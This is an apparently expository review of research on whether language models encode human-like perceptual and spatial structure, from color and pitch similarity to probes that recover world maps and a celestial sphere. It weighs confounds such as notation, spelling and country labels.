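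The same calculation also produces a color wheel. The distance from blue (#0000FF) to yellow (#FFFF00) is 442, while the distance to red is 361. Along the path from blue through green and yellow to red, the colors first get farther from blue and then closer again. A closed loop of hues is a sign of human vision when it comes from color words, but hex codes already contain the loop because engineers designed RGB for human eyes.

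The baselines of Kawakita and colleagues answer this objection well for GPT-4. If GPT-4 had simply computed RGB distances, the algorithm would have matched about 5 of its colors, not 85. The same reasoning rules out the CIELAB formula. But GPT-4 could still have worked out hue and brightness from the code and then applied what it has read about similar colors. When researchers in the six-modality study asked it to explain its color ratings, 36 percent of the explanations mentioned brightness and 35 percent mentioned hue.

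The gap between 85 and 4 may also be partly due to the rating scale. People and GPT-4 both gave ratings from 0 to 7, so two pairs of very different colors may both get a 7 even if one pair is much farther apart in CIELAB. The alignment algorithm compares the sizes of the distances as well as their order, and Kawakita and colleagues only rescaled each table to run from 0 to 1. A fairer baseline would first adjust the formula's distances to fit how people use the scale, while keeping them in the same order. This adjustment would not change the rank correlations, which differ much less (0.77 and 0.71).

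GPT-3.5's correlation with people is 0.62, about the same as that of RGB distance and lower than that of the CIELAB formula. It matches a few more colors than either, so it was probably not just computing one of them. But these figures do not show that it knew more about color similarity than anyone could work out from the digits.

Removing the digits addresses the objection more directly. The six-modality study replaced each hex code with the name of a similar color, such as "azure" or "amber", and GPT-4's correlation with people fell only from 0.84 to 0.79. GPT-4 may know the hex codes of some of these names, but different shades could share a name (two of the 14 colors both became "red"), so exact calculation was impossible. When the researchers instead replaced the codes with words that 17 people had associated with the colors while looking at them, the correlation was 0.53. GPT-4 can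 therefore judge color similarity well without a code, although we can't conclude the same about GPT-3.5 from this control.

A model might also have memorized which names go with which codes, since web pages contain many of both. GPT-4's similarity ratings held up when the researchers replaced hex codes with CIELAB coordinates, but its color naming got worse. They suggest that GPT-4 learned to name colors largely from hex codes in web pages. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a model that named colors equally well after experimenters reassigned the codes in a way that preserved the relations between colors, so memorized pairs cannot be the whole explanation for every model.

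### Are the models rating sounds or numbers?

The objection is stronger for loudness. The eight tones ranged from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, so they were 0.5 decibels apart if evenly spaced. If people's similarity ratings halved with each step, a model that only subtracted one number from the other would have a correlation of 0.90 with people, about the same as GPT-3.5's 0.89. The halving is an assumption, but any steady decline would give a similar result. A high score on this task is therefore very weak evidence of knowledge about sound.

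When pitches are given as frequencies, such as "262 hertz" and "294 hertz", a model could reproduce much of the way similarity declines with distance in pitch by comparing the numbers alone. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of whole numbers from 0 to 999, with no mention of sound. The difference between the numbers' logarithms explained 61 percent of the variation in the ratings. Pitch is also logarithmic, since each semitone multiplies the frequency by the same factor.

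The digits themselves also affected the ratings. The number of digits that must be changed, added or removed to turn one number into the other (just one for 100 and 200) explained 21 percent of the variation on its own, and the two measures together explained 73 percent. The effect weakened but did not disappear when Marjieh and colleagues told the models to treat the items as integers. Ratings of codes may therefore partly reflect how similarly the codes are spelled, which has nothing to do with the stimulus.

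The octave effect is better evidence, because neither logarithms nor shared digits would produce a jump at 12 semitones. However, a model could have matched the standard frequencies to a table of musical notes. The six-modality study tested this by shifting each frequency by a tenth of a semitone, so that it no longer belonged to any note. GPT-4's correlation with people rose from 0.92 to 0.95. The shift may have reduced GPT-4's octave peaks, which were somewhat larger than people's with the original frequencies.

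But a model can recognize that one frequency is about twice another, and its training text may have included the fact that such tones, an octave apart, sound alike. GPT-4's explanations mentioned the octave in 10 of the 13 comparisons where it applied. This shows that GPT-4 can apply a fact about hearing to unfamiliar numbers, but not that it learned the fact from patterns in how people use words for sounds rather than from a music textbook.

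Consonants, tastes and instruments were given as labels, which leave nothing to calculate, and they have the three lowest correlations in the table. We would expect this if arithmetic had raised the other scores. The correlations could also be low because flavors and instruments differ in more ways than loudness does, and because people judge consonants less consistently. Labels can reveal part of the answer, too. "Salt-sugar" and "quinine-sugar" share a word, and phonetics textbooks classify consonants by where and how speakers form them. GPT-4's explanations for consonants mentioned articulation 78 percent of the time.

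### Did GPT-4 learn about color from images?

If GPT-4 had learned about color from pictures, its color scores would not be evidence about text alone. The six-modality study therefore compared GPT-4's improvement across the senses. GPT-4 beat the average of the two older models by 0.15 for color, 0.16 for pitch, 0.16 for taste and 0.14 for consonants. Pictures should help mainly with color, so the study attributed these similar gains to better training on text.

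The comparison makes this plausible but is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-3.5 had the highest correlation for taste, and GPT-4 beat the average there only because GPT-3's low correlation had lowered it. Similar improvements could also have different causes, since images could have helped with color and text with pitch.

GPT-4 does not need to see colors to rate them. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.84 when the researchers gave it hex codes and at 0.77 when they showed it colored squares. The test with squares used one rating per pair and no examples, so it may understate what the model can do with images. Kawakita and colleagues likewise found a slightly lower matching rate with colored patches. Both results concern only the input during the test, so GPT-4 may still have learned what the codes look like from images in training.

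The gap between GPT-4's 85 matches and GPT-3.5's 11 could be due to GPT-4's training on images, but Kawakita and colleagues note that the two models also differ in size and training data. Given the objections about notation and images, few of the results are clearly due to text alone. GPT-4 does far better than the color formulas, but it learned from images. GPT-3.5 did not, and its correlation with people is no better than the formulas'.

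### Newer models with and without images

A larger comparison had mixed results. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked 39 models, some text-only and some also trained on images, to name the 330 chips. In the text version of the task, each color was a list of three decimals for red, green and blue, such as [0.28, 0.13, 0.27]. Google's Gemini 2.0 and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which both also accept images, came closest to how English speakers name colors. Many others did poorly, including Llama 3.3, a text-only model with 70 billion parameters.

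Training on images did not guarantee a close match with English, however. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 that accepts images grouped the colors more like some little-documented languages than like English, as did the text-only Olmo 2, with 32 billion parameters. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions generally matched English better. Olmo's match improved slightly during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, but most of the improvement came later. A model's score on this task therefore depends partly on how well it can follow the prompt, so a low score does not prove that it has learned little about color from text.

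Imel and Zaslavsky also tested whether the models were just repeating English color names. They randomly assigned made-up words such as "tovo" and "feglu" to colors and showed a model some of these pairings. The model then named all 330 color chips, and a sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. Over many rounds, the random assignments turned into orderly categories more like those of human languages, as had happened in an earlier experiment with people. The categories also came closer to the best possible trade-off between a simple vocabulary and a precise one. Of the models tested this way, only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the full range of vocabularies found among people, while the others settled on simple ones.

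Copying English cannot explain this result, but writing colors as numbers might. A model that gives the same word to similar sets of three numbers will turn random labels into compact blocks of color. These blocks would look orderly in CIELAB too, because colors that are close in RGB are generally close in CIELAB. Running the same experiment with a simple algorithm that gives each color the name of its nearest example could separate a bias toward human categories from a tendency to group similar numbers.

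### Codes inside text-only models

In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) studied four text-only models, so the question of images doesn't arise. The models were two versions of Llama, plus Gemma 7B and Qwen 3 4B. Singh and Chopra gave each model a short phrase such as "The description of color given as #9B081A" and, instead of collecting ratings, recorded the activation of the last token (the last piece of text) at every layer. They compared the distances between activations with human data using RSA. They also used a second score, which measured how well a two-dimensional map of the activations fit a map of the human data after rotation.

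For color, the match was weak in the early layers, peaked in the early to middle ones, and then declined, though in Qwen it recovered briefly in the later layers before declining again. At their peaks, the colors formed a ring like the human color wheel, and the tones lay along a smooth arc. Tastes formed a map with roughly the right overall shape, but the distances between individual tastes matched people's poorly, and the scores varied a lot between layers. Emotion words, included for comparison, kept their match better in the later layers. The human data for emotions came from ratings of the words themselves, so that comparison doesn't involve a sensory stimulus.

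The match is weak in the early layers partly because of the method. A hex code usually takes up several tokens, and before the first layer, the last token's vector reflects only the end of the code. The model has to combine the tokens before that vector can represent the color. This may be why the match for codes rises at first, whereas the descriptions that Loyola and colleagues tested often matched CIELAB best at layer 0. They averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each description.

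The notation objection applies here too. When Singh and Chopra had similar models complete the phrase about #9B081A, the descriptions included "dark red" and "maroon" but also "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue", which is close to the code's actual values of about 61, 3 and 10 percent of the maximum. One completion put the lightness at 12.7 percent, when it is about 32 percent. The models can recover the amounts in the code fairly accurately, even when they get the lightness wrong. Activations that contained only these three amounts could still produce a ring of hues, and activations that contained only a tone's frequency could produce an arc. Comparing each layer with RGB distance and log frequency, as well as with human judgments, would show whether the activations contain anything more.

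## How accurate a map can be read out of a language model?

Place names avoid most of the notation problem, because a model cannot calculate a latitude from the word "Lyon" the way it can calculate an amount of red from a hex code. Researchers can also state a map's errors in kilometers.

Even crude word statistics contain a rough map. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, took 50 large US cities and counted which words appeared in which paragraphs of three newspapers. They compressed the counts to 300 numbers per word, computed how similar each pair of cities was, and laid the cities out on a plane with similar ones close together. One axis correlated with longitude at 0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper, and the other with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a nearly blank sheet, the average of their marks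 for each city correlated with the true positions at 0.81 and 0.83. The newspaper map shows only relative positions, so it would fit equally well with north and south swapped. News stories often open with a city and its state, which could have linked cities in the same state, so Louwerse and Zwaan also counted how often the city names occurred within a few words of each other in a trillion words of other text. This gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.32.

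The first large neural models did little better than older word vectors. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict the locations of 3,527 cities from word2vec, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 vectors. When the probe was a small neural network, word2vec had the lowest average error, 2,612 kilometers. With a linear probe, the larger version of BERT had the lowest, 3,077 kilometers, followed by word2vec at 3,447. Probes trained on shuffled locations missed by about 7,000 to 8,000 kilometers, so the vectors did contain geographic information, but only enough to get the continent roughly right. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa beat the smaller ones, which left open whether much larger models would do better.

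### Probing Llama-2 for 39,585 places

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) probed Llama-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as the largest model in the earlier study. Its world data set has 39,585 cities, natural features and structures whose English Wikipedia articles each drew at least 5,000 views over three years. A second set has 29,997 places in the contiguous United States, including counties, colleges and zip codes. A third has 19,838 places in New York City, such as schools, churches and bridges.

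They gave each model only the name of a place and recorded the last token's activation at every layer. From these activations, they predicted latitude and longitude using a linear probe fitted with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). They also tried a nonlinear probe, a small network with 256 hidden neurons. The table gives R² on held-out places, from a layer 60 percent of the way through each model.

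| Model | World, linear | World, nonlinear | US, linear | US, nonlinear | New York, linear | New York, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The nonlinear probe never beat the linear one by more than about 0.02, and it did worse on New York. A weighted sum of these models' activations therefore recovers most of the location information that either probe can find. For word2vec, by contrast, the average error fell by over 800 kilometers when Liétard and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a neural network.

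Larger models scored higher on all three data sets. Gurnee and Tegmark also probed six Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which did much worse than Llama-2. They suspect this is because Pythia was trained on less text, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2.

Within a model, R² rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. The model first has to combine several tokens, as it does with hex codes, and must also work out which place they name. Putting ten random tokens in front of a name lowered R², as did writing the name in capitals. Asking for the latitude and longitude beforehand made almost no difference.

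### Do cities and lakes share one map?

A probe for latitude could succeed by adding together two unrelated directions, one for the latitudes of cities and another for those of lakes. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on all but one type of place, then tested them on the type left out. They scored each prediction by its proximity error, the share of all predictions that are closer to the place's true location than that prediction is. A perfect probe scores 0 and a random one 0.5.

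For Llama-2 70B, the average error on world places was 0.11 when the probe had trained on that type of place and 0.15 when it had not. The error rose from 0.17 to 0.20 on US places and from 0.27 to 0.32 in New York. Most of what the probe learns therefore carries over from one type of place to another. However, the researchers did not hold out the type that made up most of a data set, which for the world was cities and other populated places. The test does not show what the types share. A common code for countries would also carry over from cities to lakes, and Gurnee and Tegmark examined that possibility separately by holding out whole countries.

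Each probe for the 70B model has 8,192 weights per coordinate, enough to memorize many training places, so the researchers also tried fitting probes to only the largest principal components of the activations. As they added components, the rank correlation between predicted and true coordinates rose quickly, while R² rose much more slowly. They conclude that location is among the dozen or so directions along which the activations vary most, and that the probe needs further weights mainly to convert the model's layout into degrees.

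Like a high RSA score, this is stronger evidence than a high probe score alone. But a few broad directions could also explain the gap between the rank correlation and R². If they separated, say, Europe from the Americas and from East Asia, they would put places in roughly the right order from west to east, which would give a high rank correlation without locating any place exactly.

### What an R² of 0.9 means in kilometers

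R² compares a probe's errors with how spread out the places are, so the same R² can correspond to errors of very different distances. The typical (root-mean-square) error is the standard deviation of the true values times √(1 − R²). At an R² of 0.9, this is 0.32 standard deviations.

Suppose that latitude has a standard deviation of 25 degrees and longitude one of 70 degrees, which are plausible figures for places spread over the inhabited continents. If R² is 0.9 for both, the typical error is 7.9 degrees of latitude, or about 880 kilometers, and 22 degrees of longitude, or about 1,900 kilometers at the latitude of Madrid. Errors this large would put many European cities in the wrong country.

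Root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large errors, so the error for most places is smaller than this. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) repeated the experiment on the same places with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reported an average error of 535 miles (860 kilometers), about the distance from Paris to Berlin. That figure somewhat understates the error because it excludes roughly 7,000 places whose country the model could not name correctly.

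The US map has smaller errors in kilometers than the world map, even though its R² is lower. If US latitudes have a standard deviation of 5 degrees and longitudes one of 15, an R² of 0.86 corresponds to typical errors of about 210 kilometers from north to south and 480 from east to west. The New York map has even smaller errors, but it is nearly useless because they are large relative to the size of the city. With places spread out by a standard deviation of 8 kilometers in each direction, an R² of 0.36 means a typical error of 6.4 kilometers, compared with 8 for always guessing the average location.

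### How much does the spelling give away?

The spelling of a place name can hint at its location, so a probe trained on thousands of names can learn that "-ville" is common in some countries and "-grad" in others. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset also originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote such names in the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a state. The state is still in the input, though, so the model can carry it forward to the last token.

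Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well the spelling of a place's name alone predicts its location. He trained simple predictors on counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name, without using a language model. A probe has to beat this baseline before its score is evidence about the model.

| Places | Spelling alone | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
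| US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

For world places, predicting location from the spelling of the name gives a typical error of 0.62 standard deviations. Predicting it from Llama-2 70B gives 0.30, about half as much. Static word vectors also score well on these places, with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 in *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026). Llama-2's scores on world and US places are still well above what can be predicted from spelling, so it must have learned where many of these places are from its training text.

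The New York scores do not support that conclusion. The 7B model scores below the spelling floor, and the 70B model's score is within the margin of error of that floor. Gurnee and Tegmark saw the 70B model's lead on New York as a hint that large enough models could form detailed maps of single cities. Garg points out that a larger model might just be better at using the borough names and numbers in the text.

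### A sphere of stars

The night sky is a useful second case because stars have no languages or governments that would give nearby ones a shared vocabulary. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a map of the sky in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars, all 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulas and star clusters. They put each object's name into 25 unfinished sentences about nearness, such as "in star atlases X lies close to". None of the sentences mentioned coordinates.

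At each layer, they reduced the last token's activation to its top eight principal components. They then fitted a linear regression from these eight numbers to the object's position on a sphere, and tested it by predicting the position of each object when it was left out of the fit. In six of the seven models, the predictions were clearly better than chance. The best layers reached an R² of 0.65 to 0.85 and a median error of 12 to 21 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. On the Earth's surface, 12 to 21 degrees is about 1,300 to 2,300 kilometers. This is coarser than the map of cities, but the probe used only eight numbers instead of thousands.

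The errors are about as large as a constellation, whose typical radius is 10 to 15 degrees. This matters because each test leaves out only one object and trains on the rest of its constellation. When Betelgeuse is left out, the regression has still trained on Rigel, Bellatrix and Orion itself, so it could place Betelgeuse fairly well even if the language model represented only which stars belong to Orion. Holding out a constellation together with all its stars would be a harder test.

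The wording of the prompts mattered a great deal. With sentences such as "the temperature of X is", R² in the top eight components fell to almost zero, and it stayed low with 32 components. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had started with more varied prompts and kept the kinds that worked best, so their scores reflect favorable wording. The sentences about nearness also lead the model to predict a neighbor's name as the next word. Two objects with the same neighbors therefore have similar likely continuations, which could be enough to give them similar activations. If so, the model may assemble the sphere when it needs a neighbor's name, rather than keep it as a fixed part of how it represents each star. A list of which objects are neighbors can still contain a map, much as a table of distances between towns does.

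### Why a sphere and not a flat chart?

Astronomers record positions in the sky as right ascension and declination, which correspond to longitude and latitude. A model that had learned from star catalogs might therefore contain a flat chart with these two numbers as its axes, rather than a sphere. Two stars on the celestial equator at right ascensions of 10 and 350 degrees are 20 degrees apart in the sky, but a flat chart puts them 340 degrees apart, near opposite edges. On a sphere of radius 1, the straight-line distance between them is 0.35, the same as for any other pair 20 degrees apart.

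Berdnikov and Liokumovich made a table of the squared distances between the objects' activations and asked which coordinates could account for it. Squared distances suit this purpose because, by Pythagoras' theorem, the contributions of separate directions simply add up. The candidates were the two coordinates of the chart and the three of the sphere:

- x = sin(declination)
- y = cos(declination) × sin(right ascension)
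- z = cos(declination) × cos(right ascension)

The sphere's x is almost the same as the chart's declination, so the researchers compared the remaining coordinates to distinguish the sphere from the chart. Right ascension, the coordinate with the jump at the edge, contributed nothing or had a negative weight, while y and z contributed strongly. The top eight components therefore contain the sphere and not the chart.

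These studies include no comparable test for the Earth. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted latitude and longitude, jacob_drori fitted a globe, and both probes worked. The two sets of coordinates are strongly correlated, so success with one does not rule out that the model represents the other.

The models' arrangement follows the sky as people on Earth see and describe it, rather than the positions of stars in three-dimensional space. A star's distance from the center of the fitted sphere had no consistent relation to its real distance from Earth. Distance from the center depended more on the kind of object, with constellations farther out than stars.

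### Stated coordinates can be far more precise

When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked for the right ascension and declination of stars, galaxies and other non-constellation objects, the models that reason before answering placed most of them within 1 degree. That is more than ten times as precise as the geometry in their activations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b placed over 70 percent of the objects within 1 degree, even though it was the one model in which they found almost no sphere.

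Besides the form of the answer, the two tests differ in that the models could reason before stating coordinates but not before the researchers recorded their activations. Finer information could also lie outside the top eight components. Even so, a model is unlikely to get a position accurate to 1 degree from a layout that is off by 12 degrees. It more likely recalls the coordinates as text, since star catalogs and encyclopedias print so many of them. The researchers leave open what the sphere is for if the model does not need it to answer. The result also means that a low probe score does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

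The coordinates that models state for places on Earth are less reliable. Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, asked 29 models for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous towns in France. The best, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, had an average error of 87 kilometers. In a different test, *Coordinates from Context* (2025) found average errors of 215 kilometers for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 326 kilometers for a Qwen model with 72 billion.

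Some of these errors have more to do with notation than geography. Decoupes and Guille found that certain Mistral and Llama models had trouble producing negative longitudes, so towns in Brittany, west of the Greenwich meridian, were placed the same distance east of it. For a town at 4 degrees west, the missing minus sign causes an error of about 600 kilometers. They also fitted linear probes to the final layer, training on 100 towns and testing on the other 900. The probes did much better when the prompt asked about the town's location than when it contained only the name. This differs from what Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2, perhaps because the final layer holds mostly information used to predict the next word.

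### From coordinates back to places

Other tests instead give the model coordinates and have it name the place. *GPSBench* (2026) tested whether 14 models could name the city, province or country at a given point. The table shows the share of correct answers for four text-only Qwen3 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also learned from images and had the highest scores.

| Model | City | Province | Country |
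|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.0% | 26.4% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.2% | 29.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.8% | 35.2% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.8% | 52.5% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0% | 72.9% | 96.5% |

In the Qwen3 family, country and province scores improve steadily with model size, while the city score barely changes. Adding random noise to the coordinates changed the scores little, which *GPSBench* presents as evidence that the models had not just memorized particular strings of digits. This does rule out a dependence on exact strings, but small amounts of noise leave the leading digits unchanged, and a model could learn which country goes with which leading digits without connecting them to any other information about the place.

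A blogger known as henry used the same direction of questioning to draw whole maps. For *how does a blind model see the earth*, posted in August 2025, he asked dozens of models whether a given point was over land or water, usually on a grid with points every 2 degrees, which takes about 16,000 separate questions per map. He shaded each point by the probability the model gave to "Land" as opposed to "Water".

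The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, answered "Land" everywhere. At 7 billion parameters, smooth blobs appeared roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania are, and larger models produced recognizable continents. The text-only Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, drew coastlines about as sharp as those of GPT-4.1, which also learned from images. The post argues that rote memory would have left spikes of land around well-known cities instead of smooth blobs. The blobs show that the models fill in the gaps between the points they have read about, but not that they use the same map for coordinates as for place names. Some of the patterns also came from the numbers themselves, such as a large cross on one Qwen map along the points where latitude and longitude were the same number.

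Without further training, language models seem to make little use of coordinates within a single city. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three models coordinates in Los Angeles and London and compared their descriptions of each spot with text from Airbnb listings. Two of the models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B, scored lower than descriptions drawn at random from other listings, and Gemma 4 12B scored only slightly higher. The random descriptions had an unfair advantage because they were written in the style of a listing, and similar wording raises the scores.

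The comparison is fairer after the models have trained on the listings, since every version of a model has then learned the style. Models that received coordinates as text were best at reproducing descriptions of locations they had trained on. In parts of the city left out of training, models did better when Chu and colleagues replaced the coordinate text with a vector designed to be similar for nearby points. Digits identify individual places well but are a poor guide to distance, because neighboring points can differ in several digits and distant points can share most of them.

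## Is the map more than knowing which country a place is in?

Gurnee and Tegmark raise the objection to their own results that a probe can produce a good world map from a model that stores only country labels. Suppose a model has a separate direction for each country, active only for places in that country. A probe can then learn to multiply each direction by that country's latitude and longitude, which puts every place at the center of its country. The countries' positions are in the probe's weights, and the model supplies only the labels.

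Three countries are enough to see this. Imagine a model that represents each place with three numbers, which are 1 or 0 depending on whether the place is in Spain, Poland or Japan. After training on a few hundred towns, a probe would settle on weights close to these:

| Country | Vector in the model | Latitude weight | Longitude weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1, 0, 0 | 40 | −4 |
| Poland | 0, 1, 0 | 52 | 19 |
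| Japan | 0, 0, 1 | 36 | 138 |

The probe puts both Seville and Bilbao near Madrid. Its R² on those two cities plus Kraków, Gdańsk, Fukuoka and Sapporo is 0.72 for latitude and over 0.99 for longitude. Yet the model contains no geography, and its vectors for Spain and Poland are exactly as far apart (√2) as those for Spain and Japan.

The trick fails if Poland is missing from the training data. The second number is then 0 for every training town, so its weight stays at 0 and the probe gives all Polish towns the same default position. With equal numbers of Spanish and Japanese towns, that position is halfway between the centers of the two countries, in southern Uzbekistan.

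### Keeping the probe from drawing the map

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on Llama-2, leaving out one country, US state or New York borough at a time. The table gives the average proximity error, which is the share of predictions for other places that land closer to a place's true location than its own prediction does (0 is perfect and 0.5 is random).

| Model | Country in training | Country held out | State in training | State held out | Borough in training | Borough held out |
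|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The error for a held-out country more than doubles but stays far below chance, so the model must contain more than unrelated country labels. The error for a held-out borough comes close to chance. Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the held-out countries and found them in roughly the right direction relative to other places, but at the wrong coordinates. They take this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout of the world and that the probe memorizes how to convert that layout into degrees.

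They call the evidence weak because labels for larger regions could produce the same result. If the three-country model had a fourth number, equal to 1 for any place in Europe, the probe would move the held-out Polish towns from Uzbekistan toward Spain, even though the model would still contain no distances.

A rough calculation suggests that continent labels would be enough to match the proximity error for held-out countries. A predictor given only a place's continent could pick the location of another place there at random. About half of the predictions for that continent would be closer to the true location than the one it picks. Africa has about 7 percent of the places in this data set, the Americas 31, Asia 22, Europe 29 and Oceania 11, so the average proximity error would be about 0.12, lower than the 0.16 or 0.17 for held-out countries.

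The distinction between labels and a map also blurs as the labels multiply. If you know that a place is in Europe, in the Alps, in a German-speaking area and near Lake Constance, you know fairly exactly where it is. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model works somewhat like this, with reference points at several scales and each place represented as a mixture of the nearest ones, but they did not test this.

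Another way to stop a probe from supplying the geography is to give it very few examples. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) defined an east-west axis and a north-south axis from two pairs of places each. For each axis, they added the differences between the paired places' vectors and scored every other place by how closely its vector pointed in the resulting direction. With a Google embedding model and only the names of well-known places as input, the east-west scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with longitude, and the north-south scores had one of 0.62 with latitude. Two pairs are too few for a probe to learn where dozens of countries are, so this order must come from the embeddings. It could still be an order of broad regions, since an axis from American to East Asian landmarks may mainly measure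 how American or East Asian a name is.

Feuerstein and colleagues also tested whether the embeddings treat longitude as a loop. They ordered cities along three stretches of the globe, and the correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.85. But the input included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so much of the order could come from the country names, regardless of what the embedding model had learned about the cities.

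### How far do word associations go?

Places in one country share a language, a currency, institutions and neighbors, so their names appear in similar text. Liétard and colleagues had found that cities in the same country have similar vectors in BERT-era models. Barenholtz asked how much of Llama-2's map these associations could explain, and ran the same kind of probe on static embeddings of the places that Gurnee and Tegmark used. The R² of 0.50 to 0.59 mentioned earlier came from averaging the vectors of the words in each name.

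Averaged word vectors do not distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which has one static vector for each word and one for the subject of each Wikipedia article. The table compares them on 5,984 held-out places. The within-country correlation measures how well the probe orders places after subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates.

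| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | Within-country correlation, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, word average | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| fastText, word average | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.12 / 0.08 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, word average | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
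| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

The static place vectors match Pythia on R² and come within about 0.1 of Llama-2. But even an R² of 0.9 is almost no evidence that a model can locate places within a country, because differences between countries account for nearly all of the variation in the coordinates. Barenholtz shows this with a predictor that knows only each place's true country and always answers with the average position of the training places there. On a slightly larger set of places, it reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the models.

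Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This discards all the probe's information about where places lie within their countries, but R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Most of the remaining error therefore came from putting places in the wrong country or whole countries in the wrong position. jacob_drori removed places from the globe if Llama-3 could not name their country, and these included many of the places most likely to have large errors of this kind.

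To find which words carry the geographic signal, Barenholtz measured how similar the GloVe vectors of about 16,000 frequent words were to those of each place name, then correlated each word's similarity with latitude and longitude. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western ones were closer to "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim". The western places in this data set are largely American, so spelling conventions help to separate them from the rest of the world. Southern places were closer to "mozambican", "australians" and "dengue". Northern places were closer to words that are harder to interpret, including "theorem" and "xerox". No single word had a correlation above 0.45.

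Country names matter more than most other words, but most of the geographic signal doesn't depend on them. Barenholtz removed the 20 main directions spanned by 68 country names from the GloVe vectors and fitted a new probe. R² for latitude fell by 0.095 from 0.47, compared with an average drop of 0.032 for matched sets of random words.

Language models also locate places somewhat more accurately in countries that are named more often in text. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found this in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* by probing models of many sizes on the same places and counting country names in a sample of Pythia's training text. The correlation was mild, and it was not statistically significant for the smallest model. A place's own population did not correlate with the error. These results would fit a model that relies on country associations,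 but they would also fit one with a real map, because a country that is mentioned often usually has more text about its towns too.

### What is left when the country is removed

If the strict version of the objection is right and a model stores only country labels, subtracting each country's average activation from the activations of its places should leave no geographic information. In the three-country example, every vector would become 0, 0, 0.

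Barenholtz used a regression to predict activations from country labels, subtracted the predictions, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. The subtraction removed a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the activations. R² fell from 0.88 to 0.01 or less for Llama-2, and from almost 0.8 to about the same level for Pythia.

This collapse would have happened even with a perfect map, so it can't show whether a model has a map or only a list of countries. Suppose a model stored the exact latitude of every place. Subtracting the country averages would leave only the differences within countries, which make up about 4 percent of the variation in latitude, so R² could not be higher than about 0.04.

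The within-country correlations rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2, and from 0.20 to 0.47 for latitude and from 0.12 to 0.49 for longitude in Pythia. Ordering towns correctly within a country barely reduces the error of a probe that has to cover the whole world, so the first probe presumably missed much of this information. For the same reason, the lower figures in the table above probably understate what the activations contain.

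Static word vectors account for only part of this order. When Barenholtz also removed everything in the remainder that these vectors could predict, Llama-2's correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing random directions with the same total variance instead left the correlations at 0.54 and 0.52.

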